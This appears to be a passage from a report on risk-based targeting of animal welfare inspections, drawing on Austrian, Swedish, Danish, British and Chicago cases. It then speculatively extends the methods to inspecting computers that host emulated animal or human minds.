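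Most inspectorates could more realistically predict severity. In the OSHA study, choosing workplaces by predicted injuries prevented almost as many injuries as choosing them by the predicted effect of a visit. To train a model on severity, an inspectorate needs enough serious cases with a consistent rating. About 2,200 British inspections from 2007 to 2013 found unnecessary suffering, which is probably enough, but Finland had only two urgent cases on cattle farms in 2025, which is far too few.

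Farmers may also respond to visits differently from factory managers. A company with many injuries usually has staff who can repair a machine or change a procedure, and a fine gives it a reason to do so. If animals are starving because the farmer is ill or depressed, a visit may achieve little unless somebody also takes over the feeding or removes the animals. An inspectorate that targets the most severe cases would therefore need enough time and money to deal with what its inspectors find.

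## What do targeted inspections miss?

In the invented region, inspectors who make 400 visits with a lift of 3 miss 704 of the 800 farms with violations. If the missed farms varied at random from year to year, inspectors would eventually reach most of them. But targeting can pass over the same farms every year because no inspector has ever been there, inspectors don't check for the problem, or the owner has found a way to avoid selection. Keepers who know the inspectorate rates them low-risk may also take less care.

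### Farms without a record

An inspectorate can record violations only where it sends inspectors. If it uses those records to plan its next visits, where it has already inspected affects where it inspects next.

Suppose a region has two districts, east and west, each with 1,000 farms, 8% of which have a violation. The inspectorate makes 200 visits a year. Its office is in the east, so it starts with 150 visits there and 50 in the west.

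1. In the first year, inspectors find violations on 12 farms in the east and 4 in the west.
2. The inspectorate sees three times as many violations in the east and moves the other 50 visits there.
3. In the second year, inspectors find violations on 16 farms in the east and none in the west, which seems to confirm the decision.
4. In the third year, the share of farms with violations in the west doubles to 16%. Nobody notices, because no inspector goes there.

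The inspectorate could have avoided this in the first year by comparing the two districts' hit rates, which were both 8%. By the second year, it no longer had a hit rate for the west.

Targeting can miss individual farms in the same way. A farm that no inspector has visited can't have a recorded violation, however badly the farmer treats his animals. After 2010, the British points score gave such a farm 0 points, the same as a farm that inspectors had found compliant.

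About 86% of livestock farms in Styria had no inspection result in five years, as the 3,122 inspection records that Obenaus and colleagues used came from only 2,808 farms. They acknowledge that they had outcomes only for farms that the existing system had brought to the authorities' attention, so their model predicts recorded violations rather than all violations. Complaints give the authorities some information about the other farms, but Obenaus and colleagues think this only partly makes up for the missing results.

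The researchers avoided the serious error of counting uninspected farms as compliant, which would have led the model to rate farms as safe because officials tend not to visit them. The Styrian model can still be wrong about kinds of farm that officials have rarely visited, because it has few results to learn from. If it gives those farms low scores and the inspectorate follows the ranking strictly, the next version will have even fewer results from them. The researchers propose using the model alongside the broader sampling that Austria requires, which would limit this effect.

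### What inspectors check

Inspectors find only the problems they look for. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* (Lundmark Hedman, Hultgren and colleagues, 2018) compared two sets of inspections of dairy farms in one Swedish county from 2010 to 2013. The county administrative board checked 458 farms against the law, and the dairy company Arla Foods checked 472 against its own standard. Both inspected 328 of the farms.

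The board and Arla found problems at similar rates, but the problems differed. The board found at least one violation in 58% of its cases (a case is a first inspection together with any follow-ups), and Arla found at least one deficiency in 51%. The board more often recorded dirty cattle, poor calf housing, overcrowding, bad floors and too little time on pasture. Arla more often recorded dirty cowsheds, overgrown claws, and problems with feed and water.

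Part of the difference came from the rules. The law required an alarm on the ventilation system and Arla's standard didn't, while only Arla required farmers to clip their cows' coats. Arla's inspectors also noticed more bad claws, probably because Arla hired them from an advisory organisation that was working to improve claw health. The two sets of inspections took place at different times, so some farms may also have changed between visits.

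The number of problems inspectors record can depend heavily on what they pay attention to. In Arla's own statistics, counts of problems with cleanliness, body condition and claws more than doubled over ten years. Lundmark Hedman and colleagues attribute the increase to changes in focus, guidelines and inspector training, since the requirements had stayed the same. An inspectorate that used such counts to measure risk would have concluded that the cows' welfare was getting worse.

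Inspectors can also miss a problem that is present on almost every farm. About 95% of pigs in Danish herds have docked tails, although the EU has banned routine docking since 1993. Yet Rigsrevisionen found that the Danish farm subsidy agency had not cut any producer's subsidy for breaking the docking rules in 518 visits from 2019 to 2024. The likely reason is that the food authority had told the agency not to check all of the docking rules. A model built from those visits could not be used to find illegally docked pigs, and random inspections with the same checklist would miss them too.

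### Strict and lenient inspectors

Two inspectors with the same checklist can reach different results. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the Chicago restaurant model, in which a key factor is who carries out the inspection. The strictest group of inspectors cited critical violations about 16 times as often as the most lenient. To check whether the strict group had dirtier restaurants, the researchers looked at restaurants that inspectors from two or more groups had visited. They concluded that the inspectors caused the difference.

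Each inspector worked in only part of the city, so the model prioritised whole neighbourhoods. In a simulation, inspections in the model's order found critical violations sooner than average in four of the city's nine areas and at least ten days later than average in two others. Under the original schedule, all nine areas had been close to the average. A farm inspectorate could similarly end up visiting a district less often because its veterinarian is lenient and records few violations.

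Differences among Arla's 11 inspectors were much smaller and accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in results. But a rough calculation from that figure suggests that a fairly strict inspector would find a deficiency in about 59% of cases and a fairly lenient one in about 43%. The same estimate wasn't possible for the county board's 76 inspectors, because several often worked on one case. The researchers suspected that the board's inspectors agreed less than Arla's did, since there were more of them and their guidelines were sometimes imprecise.

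Singh and colleagues tested several remedies and found that changing how the city used its existing model helped more than training a new one to be fairer. The city could hide the inspector's group when calculating scores, or keep each inspector's list of restaurants and use the model only to sort that list.

The second method would be easy to apply to farm inspections. Each veterinarian would visit the riskiest farms in their own district, so visits would not shift to a neighboring district just because its veterinarian is stricter. However, the inspectorate could no longer send more inspectors to a district where conditions really are worse.

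### How Danish pig producers could avoid selection

Denmark has about 3,000 pig producers. The food authority is responsible for inspecting all of them, and the farm subsidy agency also has to check the roughly 2,000 that receive EU subsidies. In 2024 the authority inspected 966 herds and the agency inspected 67 producers. In an April 2026 audit, Rigsrevisionen called both bodies' basis for choosing producers highly unsatisfactory.

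The auditors' main criticism of the food authority was that it assesses risk by herd rather than by producer. In early 2026, 789 producers had two to four herds and 250 had five to twelve. The authority also sets sanctions by herd, so a producer doesn't get a stiffer sanction if inspectors find untreated sick pigs in one herd and later find the same problem in another of the producer's herds.

Inspecting one herd at a time also makes the docking rules hard to enforce. Danish rules let a producer dock tails routinely if the farm that will receive the pigs needs them docked, even if he owns both farms. An inspector in the first herd can't see whether conditions in the second justify the docking. A producer can therefore use the conditions in his worst barn to justify docking all his pigs.

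The subsidy agency could miss producers for a different reason. It selected them by the company registration number on their subsidy applications. A farmer could register his pigs under one company and claim subsidies for his fields under another. The agency's list would then contain only the second company, which had no pigs to inspect.

To see whether this happened, the auditors compared the two bodies' registers. About 1,000 company numbers listed with pigs in the food authority's register were missing from the subsidy agency's. Many of these gaps could have a legitimate explanation, since a producer without eligible land has no subsidy to claim. The auditors therefore picked 100 of the numbers at random and found that 21 belonged to producers that had received subsidies under another company number. These included some of the country's largest pig producers, with millions of kroner in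 subsidies.

If the sample is typical, about 210 producers were missing from the agency's list for this reason, though the number could be anywhere from 140 to 300. The auditors considered the sample too small for a reliable estimate, and they describe the 21 cases only as possible signs of artificial splitting. A family may separate its land from its animals for other reasons, such as tax or inheritance, but its pigs still drop off the list.

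Two of the 21 are more suspicious. Both had already lost part of their subsidies for breaking pig welfare rules, and then disappeared from the agency's list, one in 2021 and the other in 2022, after they began to claim under a different number. This put them out of reach of the agency's checks and its larger cuts for repeat violations.

The food authority also did not follow up on a herd that got a new company number before the follow-up was due. It treated the old herd as closed, even if the same pigs were still in the same barn. The auditors found producers that had changed their number after a formal warning, but did not establish why.

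Some producers had much less time to react. In one case, the inspection began about 20 minutes after the agency gave notice, and the farmer killed six pigs in that time. He told the inspectors that he would have killed a seventh, which was visibly ill, but had run out of cartridges for his bolt gun.

### How the agencies replied

The food authority maintains that inspecting herds amounts to inspecting producers, and has put the question to the European Commission. It also rejected the criticism that it ignores the subsidy agency's findings when deciding whether a violation is a repeat, arguing that another agency's decision is not a valid basis for a stiffer sanction. The auditors disagreed because the subsidy agency's welfare checks fall within the food authority's own field.

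The subsidy agency had known about the splitting of farms since at least 2021, when the auditors raised it in an earlier report. It replied that the EU had also criticised its checks and that it had agreed on a new method with the Commission in 2025. From 2026, it looks for artificial splitting in every subsidy check. Rigsrevisionen has not yet assessed whether this works.

The members of parliament who oversee the audit office sharply criticised both ministries and recommended that they consider putting a single body in charge. Resources are also a problem. B.T.'s *Dyrevelfærdskontrollen halter og Wammen varsler akutpakke* (2026) reported in September that about 1,500 follow-up welfare inspections from 2025 and the first half of 2026 had not taken place. Better selection would not help much with these, because the authority already knows which farms it has to revisit. Ipsen's *Wammen vil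 rydde op efter 1.500 manglende dyrevelfærdskontroller* (2026) reports that the country will also miss the agreed number of inspections of pig and cattle herds in 2026.

### Deterrence on farms with a low risk rating

Rigsrevisionen assumed that inspections can prevent violations only if every business has some chance of being selected. Under strict targeting, a farm ranked as low risk has no chance of being inspected unless someone complains, and its owner may realise this after 15 years without an inspection. Even a Danish farmer with a bad record can expect a break after an inspection, because the food authority doesn't normally return to the same herd within three years except to follow up.

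The chance of a visit matters less if the penalty is small. The Danish subsidy agency visited about 3.4% of the producers on its list in 2024. When it cut subsidies, it used the lowest rates, 1% and 3%, about 85% of the time. A producer with a lasting violation and an average chance of a visit could therefore expect to lose about 0.1% of his subsidy a year (3.4% of 3%). A producer with a low risk rating could expect to lose less. If a violation saves a producer more than he can expect to lose, the subsidy cuts give him little financial reason to stop.

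The food authority's sanctions were mild too. About 4% of the violations it found led to a police report, and it rarely became stricter with repeat offenders. The auditors reviewed 47 of the authority's cases. It had grounds for a stiffer sanction in 19 of them but imposed one in only three.

It is uncertain whether farmers with a low rating take less care. Many would look after their animals properly without any inspections, and others worry more about neighbours or customers than about a fine. In the Gujarat experiment, doubling inspections at randomly chosen factories improved compliance only slightly, which suggests that a small rise in the chance of a visit has little effect by itself. An inspectorate could test this on farms by telling a random half of its low-rated farms their rating, then visiting a sample from each half unannounced.

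### What a baseline sample costs

The usual remedy is to choose some farms at random. Without that baseline, a high hit rate is hard to interpret. In autumn 2024, the Danish food authority made targeted checks of medicine use on 50 pig farms and imposed sanctions on 22 of them, or 44%, according to Világgazdaság's *Antibiotikum botrány* (2026). The Hungarian newspaper called this a bombshell for the European pig market in its headline, but warned in the article that the result does not represent all Danish pig farms. If 11% of all pig farms had such violations, the authority targeted its visits well, finding violations at four times the overall rate (a lift of 4). If 44% did, its targeting was no better than random selection, and the whole industry has a serious problem.

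In the invented region, if 100 of the 400 visits are random, inspectors find violations on about 80 farms instead of 96. The table shows the results for other splits.

| Random visits out of 400 | Farms with violations found | Margin of error for an 8% base rate, one year | Margin after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 40 | 90 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 100 | 80 | 5 points | 3 points |
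| 200 | 64 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 400 | 32 | 3 points | 1 point |

An inspectorate finds about 0.16 fewer violations for each targeted visit it replaces with a random one, or roughly one fewer for every six visits replaced. The real loss is probably smaller, because an inspectorate that replaces 100 targeted visits will drop the farms at the bottom of its target list, where it was least likely to find a violation. If those 100 visits had a hit rate of 16% instead of 24%, replacing them with random ones would mean finding 8 fewer violations instead of 16 fewer.

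In return, the inspectorate can check whether its targeting works. The 100 random visits would find about 8 farms with violations and the 300 targeted ones about 72. From one year's results, the lift could be from about 1.5 to 6, so the inspectorate would know that targeting works better than random selection but not how much better. After four years, the range would narrow to about 2 to 4.

Random visits also reach farms without a record, which slowly breaks the feedback loop. At 100 visits a year, an inspectorate would need several decades to reach most of the region's 10,000 farms. Each farm would have about a 1% chance of a random visit each year, which is a weak deterrent but better than none.

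A baseline sample of random visits is of little use for finding the rarest and worst cases. In Great Britain, inspectors found unnecessary suffering on about one in 790 random visits, so an inspectorate making 100 random visits a year would find about one such case every eight years. It would need complaints and slaughterhouse reports to find the others.

### How large the random share should be

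Inspectorates and lawmakers usually set the number of random inspections as a percentage of the total, such as the 20% to 25% in the former EU subsidy rules. But the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of random visits. An inspectorate that makes 4,000 visits a year and chooses 200 of the farms at random, or 5%, gets the same margin of error, 4 percentage points, as one that chooses half of its 400 at random. An inspectorate that makes 40 visits a year and chooses a quarter of the farms at random would learn almost nothing from those ten visits. It would do better to combine its results with those of neighbouring inspectorates.

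An inspectorate that makes about 400 visits a year, like Styria's, could reasonably compromise on 100 random visits if it combines the results over several years. If it has never tested its targeting, it should start with more, because random visits may find violations almost as often as targeted ones, and would find them equally often if the lift is 1. An inspectorate that has measured a lift of 3 and whose rules haven't changed could reduce the random visits to 40 or 50, as long as it doesn't need separate figures for each species.

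The random visits should take place every year. If an inspectorate makes them only every third year, it could take three years to notice that violations have doubled in a district that gets no targeted visits.

### Selecting by owner and rotating inspectors

A random sample can include only farms on the list, so it would have missed the Danish producers that had left it. To find them, an inspectorate has to compare registers, as the auditors did, and link farms that belong to the same people. The data for this often exist. The Styrian model already included the number of farms belonging to each person associated with a farm. In Denmark, every livestock site has a number that stays the same when the owner changes. The food authority could use it to send an inspector back to a site even if the company has a new name.

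Selecting by owner needs some care with large producers. If each herd has an 8% chance of a violation, a producer with 33 herds has a 94% chance of at least one, so an inspectorate that flagged every owner with any past violation would soon flag almost every large producer. It should instead compare owners by violations per visit. It could then inspect two or three herds of an owner with a high rate, choosing at least one at random so that the owner can't prepare just one barn for the inspection.

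The simplest way to deal with differences between inspectors is to send a different one each time. A farm's record would then depend less on one person's standards, and a lenient inspector could not keep a bad farm off the target list for ten years. The inspectorate should assign inspectors at random and record who made each visit. In the Swedish county, up to nine official inspectors had worked on a single case, but because they had not been assigned and recorded in this way, the researchers could not separate one inspector's effect from another's.

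Rotation adds travel time, and inspectors lose some of the local knowledge that helps them spot trouble. Rotation also takes a long time to show which inspectors are strict. An inspectorate would need about 180 randomly assigned visits by each inspector to distinguish one who finds violations on 4% of farms from one who finds them on 12%.

Joint training is quicker. Styria's official veterinarians regularly attend sessions where they practise applying the same criteria. An inspectorate could go further by sending two inspectors to the same farm on the same day and having each fill in the checklist alone. Any disagreement would come from the inspectors, because both would have seen the same animals.

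## Which signals could guide inspection of computers that host emulated minds?

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technique for scanning a particular brain in detail and building a computer model that reproduces its behaviour. A model of a mouse's brain might be able to suffer as a mouse does. An emulation host is an organisation whose computers run these models. Nobody has yet shown that they can build such a model, and emulation hosts seem to have no inspectorate, so any method of choosing which hosts to inspect has to borrow from the inspection of farms and laboratories.

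### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to reproduce a brain's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal processes that produce them, at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

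*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts a model as a minimal emulation only if it covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of their connections, includes different cell types and works on the timescale at which neurons fire. A model that meets these conditions can still be inaccurate.

### Progress by late 2026

Researchers have come closest with the fruit fly. In 2024 they published a map of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons. A map of the male's brain and central nervous system followed in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

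Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by the number of contacts between the two cells. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test matched experiments, but these predictions concerned only feeding and antennal grooming.

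In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, connected this model to a virtual fly body, which walked, cleaned its head and ate. The company described this as uploading a fly. The brain map contains no muscles, though, so Eon's engineers had to design the link between the neurons and the joints. By mid-October the company had published no peer-reviewed paper on the project.

An inspector can't tell from lifelike movement whether a host is running an emulation. In a deliberately absurd experiment described in *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a small network to translate between them. Although worms have no legs, the fly walked realistically.

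In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at a wave of hobby projects that followed the September map, including a virtual fly that seemed to play a video game. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains aren't conscious. The first claim has good technical grounds because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. The second is harder to establish because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

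Emulated mammals are much further off. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly's. The plan looks optimistic, since Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every firing of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

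Some projects with similar names have a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about its feasibility. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* describes another project, in which the company Exin let an AI system show pictures and play sounds to a live mouse for three nights and learn to predict its reactions. A model that only learns to predict reactions is a simulation, however accurate it becomes. The mouse results also come from one animal and have not been peer reviewed.

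### Why an emulation might suffer

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy: people should treat an emulated animal as they would the real one unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a rat feels pain because of how its brain works, a program that works the same way may feel pain too. A sceptic can reply that a program only represents pain, as a weather model represents rain. Sandberg doesn't claim to know that the sceptic is wrong, but argues for erring on the side of caution.

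In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he said that contrary evidence could include electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's. He also suggested "virtual painkillers", which would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. These could work better than real painkillers, but wouldn't protect an emulation from other harms he considers, such as a monotonous environment, damage or endless hibernation. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises another of his suggestions, that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

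The principle gives an emulated fly little protection, because laboratory rules place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates. It is also hard to apply to a hybrid like the digital sphinx, which has a worm's connections and a fly's body.

### Proposals for oversight

No published proposal seems to include a method for choosing which hosts to inspect, but several contain ideas that an inspectorate could use.

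*The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British system for animal experiments, in which each project, researcher and establishment needs a licence and the project application must weigh harms against benefits. The system covers living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it probably doesn't cover programs. If a country set up a similar system for emulations, its inspectors would have a description of every planned experiment before their first visit.

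A licensing system limited to research could miss many hosts. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) points out that a clinic, an employer or an online platform can simulate people's reactions as part of ordinary business, which research ethics may not cover. It calls for proportionate review when institutions run high-risk simulations. It focuses on the people the models represent, but a company that ran emulations commercially could escape oversight in the same way.

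*Sims and Vulnerability* treats protecting emulations as a problem of institutional design and prefers several competing bodies to a central one. Competition could keep one weak inspectorate from failing every emulation. But if each body kept its own records, none would have a host's full history, so they would need a shared register.

Early versions of an emulation may need the most attention. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an emulation built from averages of thousands of brain scans, whose processing is at first so incoherent that she can hardly have beliefs or desires. It is unclear how anyone should treat her at that stage. The paper also criticises the lack of ethical reflection in current simulations of disease, citing researchers who simulated the progression of Parkinson's disease and remarked that virtual interventions, unlike those on people, have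 no limits.

### The unit of inspection

Before choosing signals, an inspectorate has to decide whether to select hosts, machines or individual emulations for inspection. Denmark's practice of assessing herds instead of their owners shows that this choice can matter a lot. It would be a bigger problem with software, because a host could move an emulation to a rented computer in another country within minutes, and one machine could run emulations for several hosts.

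The choice of unit also changes the base rate. Suppose 50 hosts run a total of 5,000 emulations, and ten hosts each mistreat one. Then 20% of hosts have a violation, but only 0.2% of emulations are affected. Selecting hosts makes most sense, since they can be held legally responsible, and inspectors can then examine a random sample of each selected host's emulations. The inspectorate would still need a list of machines to check that each host has declared everything it runs.

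### Candidate signals

The table applies signals from farm and laboratory inspection to hosts. The last column separates published ideas from inferences. Some of the concerns come from Sandberg, but using them to select hosts for inspection is an inference.

| Farm or laboratory signal | Possible equivalent at a host | Record needed | How it could mislead | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past violations | Violations at any site with the same owner | Inspection results linked to owners | No results exist in the first year, and later ones depend on where inspectors went | Inference from farms |
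| Mortality | Runs ended early or after signs of distress | Start, end and reason for each run, with brain activity | A careful host may end runs sooner | Inference from farms; Sandberg discusses ending emulations |
| Herd size | Number, species and running speed of emulations | Register of emulations and copies, with computing time | Many simple emulations may outweigh a few complex ones | Inference from farms; Sandberg raises copies and speed |
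| Late notifications | Late or missing logs | Time of each event and of its entry in the log | A software fault can delay logs, and a bad host can file on time | Inference from farms |
| Type of research project | Experiments expected to be severe | Project plan with expected severity and pain controls | The host may understate severity | Sandberg's severity and painkiller proposals; inference from laboratory law |
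| Complaints | Reports by staff or emulations | A reporting channel outside the host's control | The host can silence or alter an emulation | Inference from farms |

**Number and speed.** A host's size depends on how much time its emulations experience, as well as on how many there are. Suppose that over ten days, one host runs 500 mouse emulations at normal speed and another runs two at 1,000 times normal speed. The first host produces 5,000 mouse-days of experience and the second produces 20,000. A count of emulations would rank the first host far higher, even though the mice at the second experience four times as much time in total.

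Speed also affects how soon an inspector has to arrive. Britain's 24-hour target for the most serious farm complaints would be about 2.7 years for an emulation at 1,000 times normal speed. An inspectorate would therefore need the power to order a pause as soon as it receives a serious report, before sending an inspector.

It isn't clear whether two copies of an emulation in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. An inspectorate could therefore report both the total number of emulations and the number of distinct ones, instead of building an answer into a single score.

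Ended runs would be an even more ambiguous sign of poor welfare than deaths on a farm, since a laboratory may stop thousands of runs when an experiment ends. Counting them would also make a host that stops a run at the first sign of distress look worse than one that lets it continue.

The delay between the first sign of distress and the host's response would be a better signal. A host that pauses a distressed emulation after ten minutes of emulated time is probably more careful than one that takes three weeks. This comparison only works if hosts look for distress in the same way, because a host with no detector will report no cases. The detectors' results would also be uncertain, because researchers would have to compare an emulation's activity with incomplete recordings from real animals.

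Ending a run may itself be harmful. MercatorNet, a news and opinion site, quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it would also be wrong to pull the plug on the patient's emulation. He thinks hosts could end up with many emulation "patients". An inspectorate should therefore record whether a host paused, saved or deleted an emulation, because a count of ended runs would not distinguish between the three.

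Late logs would be a weaker signal than late calf registrations, because computers normally write logs automatically and a delay is more likely to come from a technical fault. A missing log would be a stronger warning, because it could hide an entire run. The inspectorate could compare the logs with electricity or cloud-computing bills, which, like a rendering company's count of dead animals, are produced by someone else. If a host logged 100 hours of running time but paid for 1,000, an inspector would have good reason to visit, although other work on the same machines might explain the difference.

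Expected severity is probably the most useful signal at the start, because a host can supply it before running anything. An emulated mouse in a study of chronic pain should rank above one that explores a maze. The inspectorate shouldn't rely on the host's own rating. It could have an outsider rate the project as if it used the real animal, in line with Sandberg's principle, and lower the rating only if the host showed that its virtual painkillers worked.

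An emulated mouse can't complain, so its protection would depend on staff reporting mistreatment. An emulated person could complain, but the host would control everything that person sees, says and remembers, and could even replace them with a copy saved before the complaint. A lack of complaints would therefore be very weak evidence of good treatment. The number of complaints could also exaggerate a problem, since 1,000 copies might report the same event. Some complaints might not come from emulations, because a language model trained on a person's diary could write a moving one. The inspectorate should count causes of complaint instead of messages, and protect staff who report their employer.

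### Starting without past inspections

A new inspectorate has no past inspections to train a machine-learning model on. It can't use a model built for farms either, because a link between cattle deaths and violations on Austrian farms is no evidence of how computer logs relate to the treatment of emulated mice.

An inspectorate would have few violations to learn from for a long time. If it found four a year, it would need more than 60 years to collect the 250 or so that the Styrian researchers used. By then, hosts would be using different technology, so the oldest records would be of little use.

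Inspectors also can't record a violation until a law defines one. Legislators would have to decide, for example, whether a host must log every run, use virtual painkillers or get permission to delete an emulation.

### A first year with 50 hosts and 10 visits

Suppose such a law exists, and 50 hosts have registered and declared the number, species and speed of their emulations and the expected severity of their experiments. The inspectorate can make ten visits. It could divide them like this:

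| Basis for selection | Visits | How the inspectorate chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4 | By lot from all 50 hosts, before any other choice |
| Expert criteria | 4 | Highest scores among the other 46 |
| Complaints | 2 | Most serious reports during the year |

The random draw gives every host an 8% chance of a visit, on top of any chance from its score or a complaint. A panel of neuroscientists, laboratory-animal veterinarians and computer engineers could set the expert criteria, giving most weight to severity, then to the species and the amount of emulated time, and less to late logs. The panel should record all 50 scores before the first visit, including those of the randomly selected hosts, so nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the results. If no serious complaint arrives by November, the inspectorate can draw two more hosts at random.

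If the panel judges well, the inspectorate would probably find more violations by visiting the ten highest-scoring hosts, but nobody has tested the panel's judgement.

Suppose inspectors find violations at one of the four randomly selected hosts, two of the four that the panel chose and one of the two they visited after complaints. The overall hit rate is 40%, but inspectors can estimate the base rate only from the four random visits, which are compatible with any number of hosts in violation from 1 to 39.

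The panel's choices seem to have a lift of 2. However, with three violations in eight visits, at least two of the violations would fall in the panel's group by chance half the time. As with farms, distinguishing a hit rate of 20% from one of 40% would take about 80 visits of each kind, or 20 years at four of each a year.

Finding no violations would be hardly more informative. If 25 of the 50 hosts had a violation, four random visits would still miss them all about one time in 18. Even if the inspectorate made all ten visits at random and found no violations, as many as 11 hosts could plausibly have one.

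In the first year, inspectors would learn more about inspection itself, including how long a visit takes, whether they can understand the logs, and whether hosts had declared all their machines. They could also test their consistency more easily than on a farm, because two inspectors can independently judge copies of the same records. They should work from the recorded activity rather than rerun a saved emulation, because rerunning it could repeat any suffering in it.

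Because there are only 50 hosts, the inspectorate could also check every host's logs remotely each year and, if it made no repeat visits, visit every host once in five years. Neither would be possible in a region with thousands of farms. To meet the EU's minimum for laboratories, which is inspecting one third of users a year, it would need 17 visits a year instead of ten. The extra visits might be a better use of money than refining the scores, at least until the inspectorate has enough results to test them.

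Inspectors could find that a host switched off an emulated mouse's virtual painkillers and let the run continue through three weeks of distress signals, and the law could treat this as a violation. But even with more visits, they could not establish whether the mouse suffered, because inspection records can't show whether an emulation is conscious.
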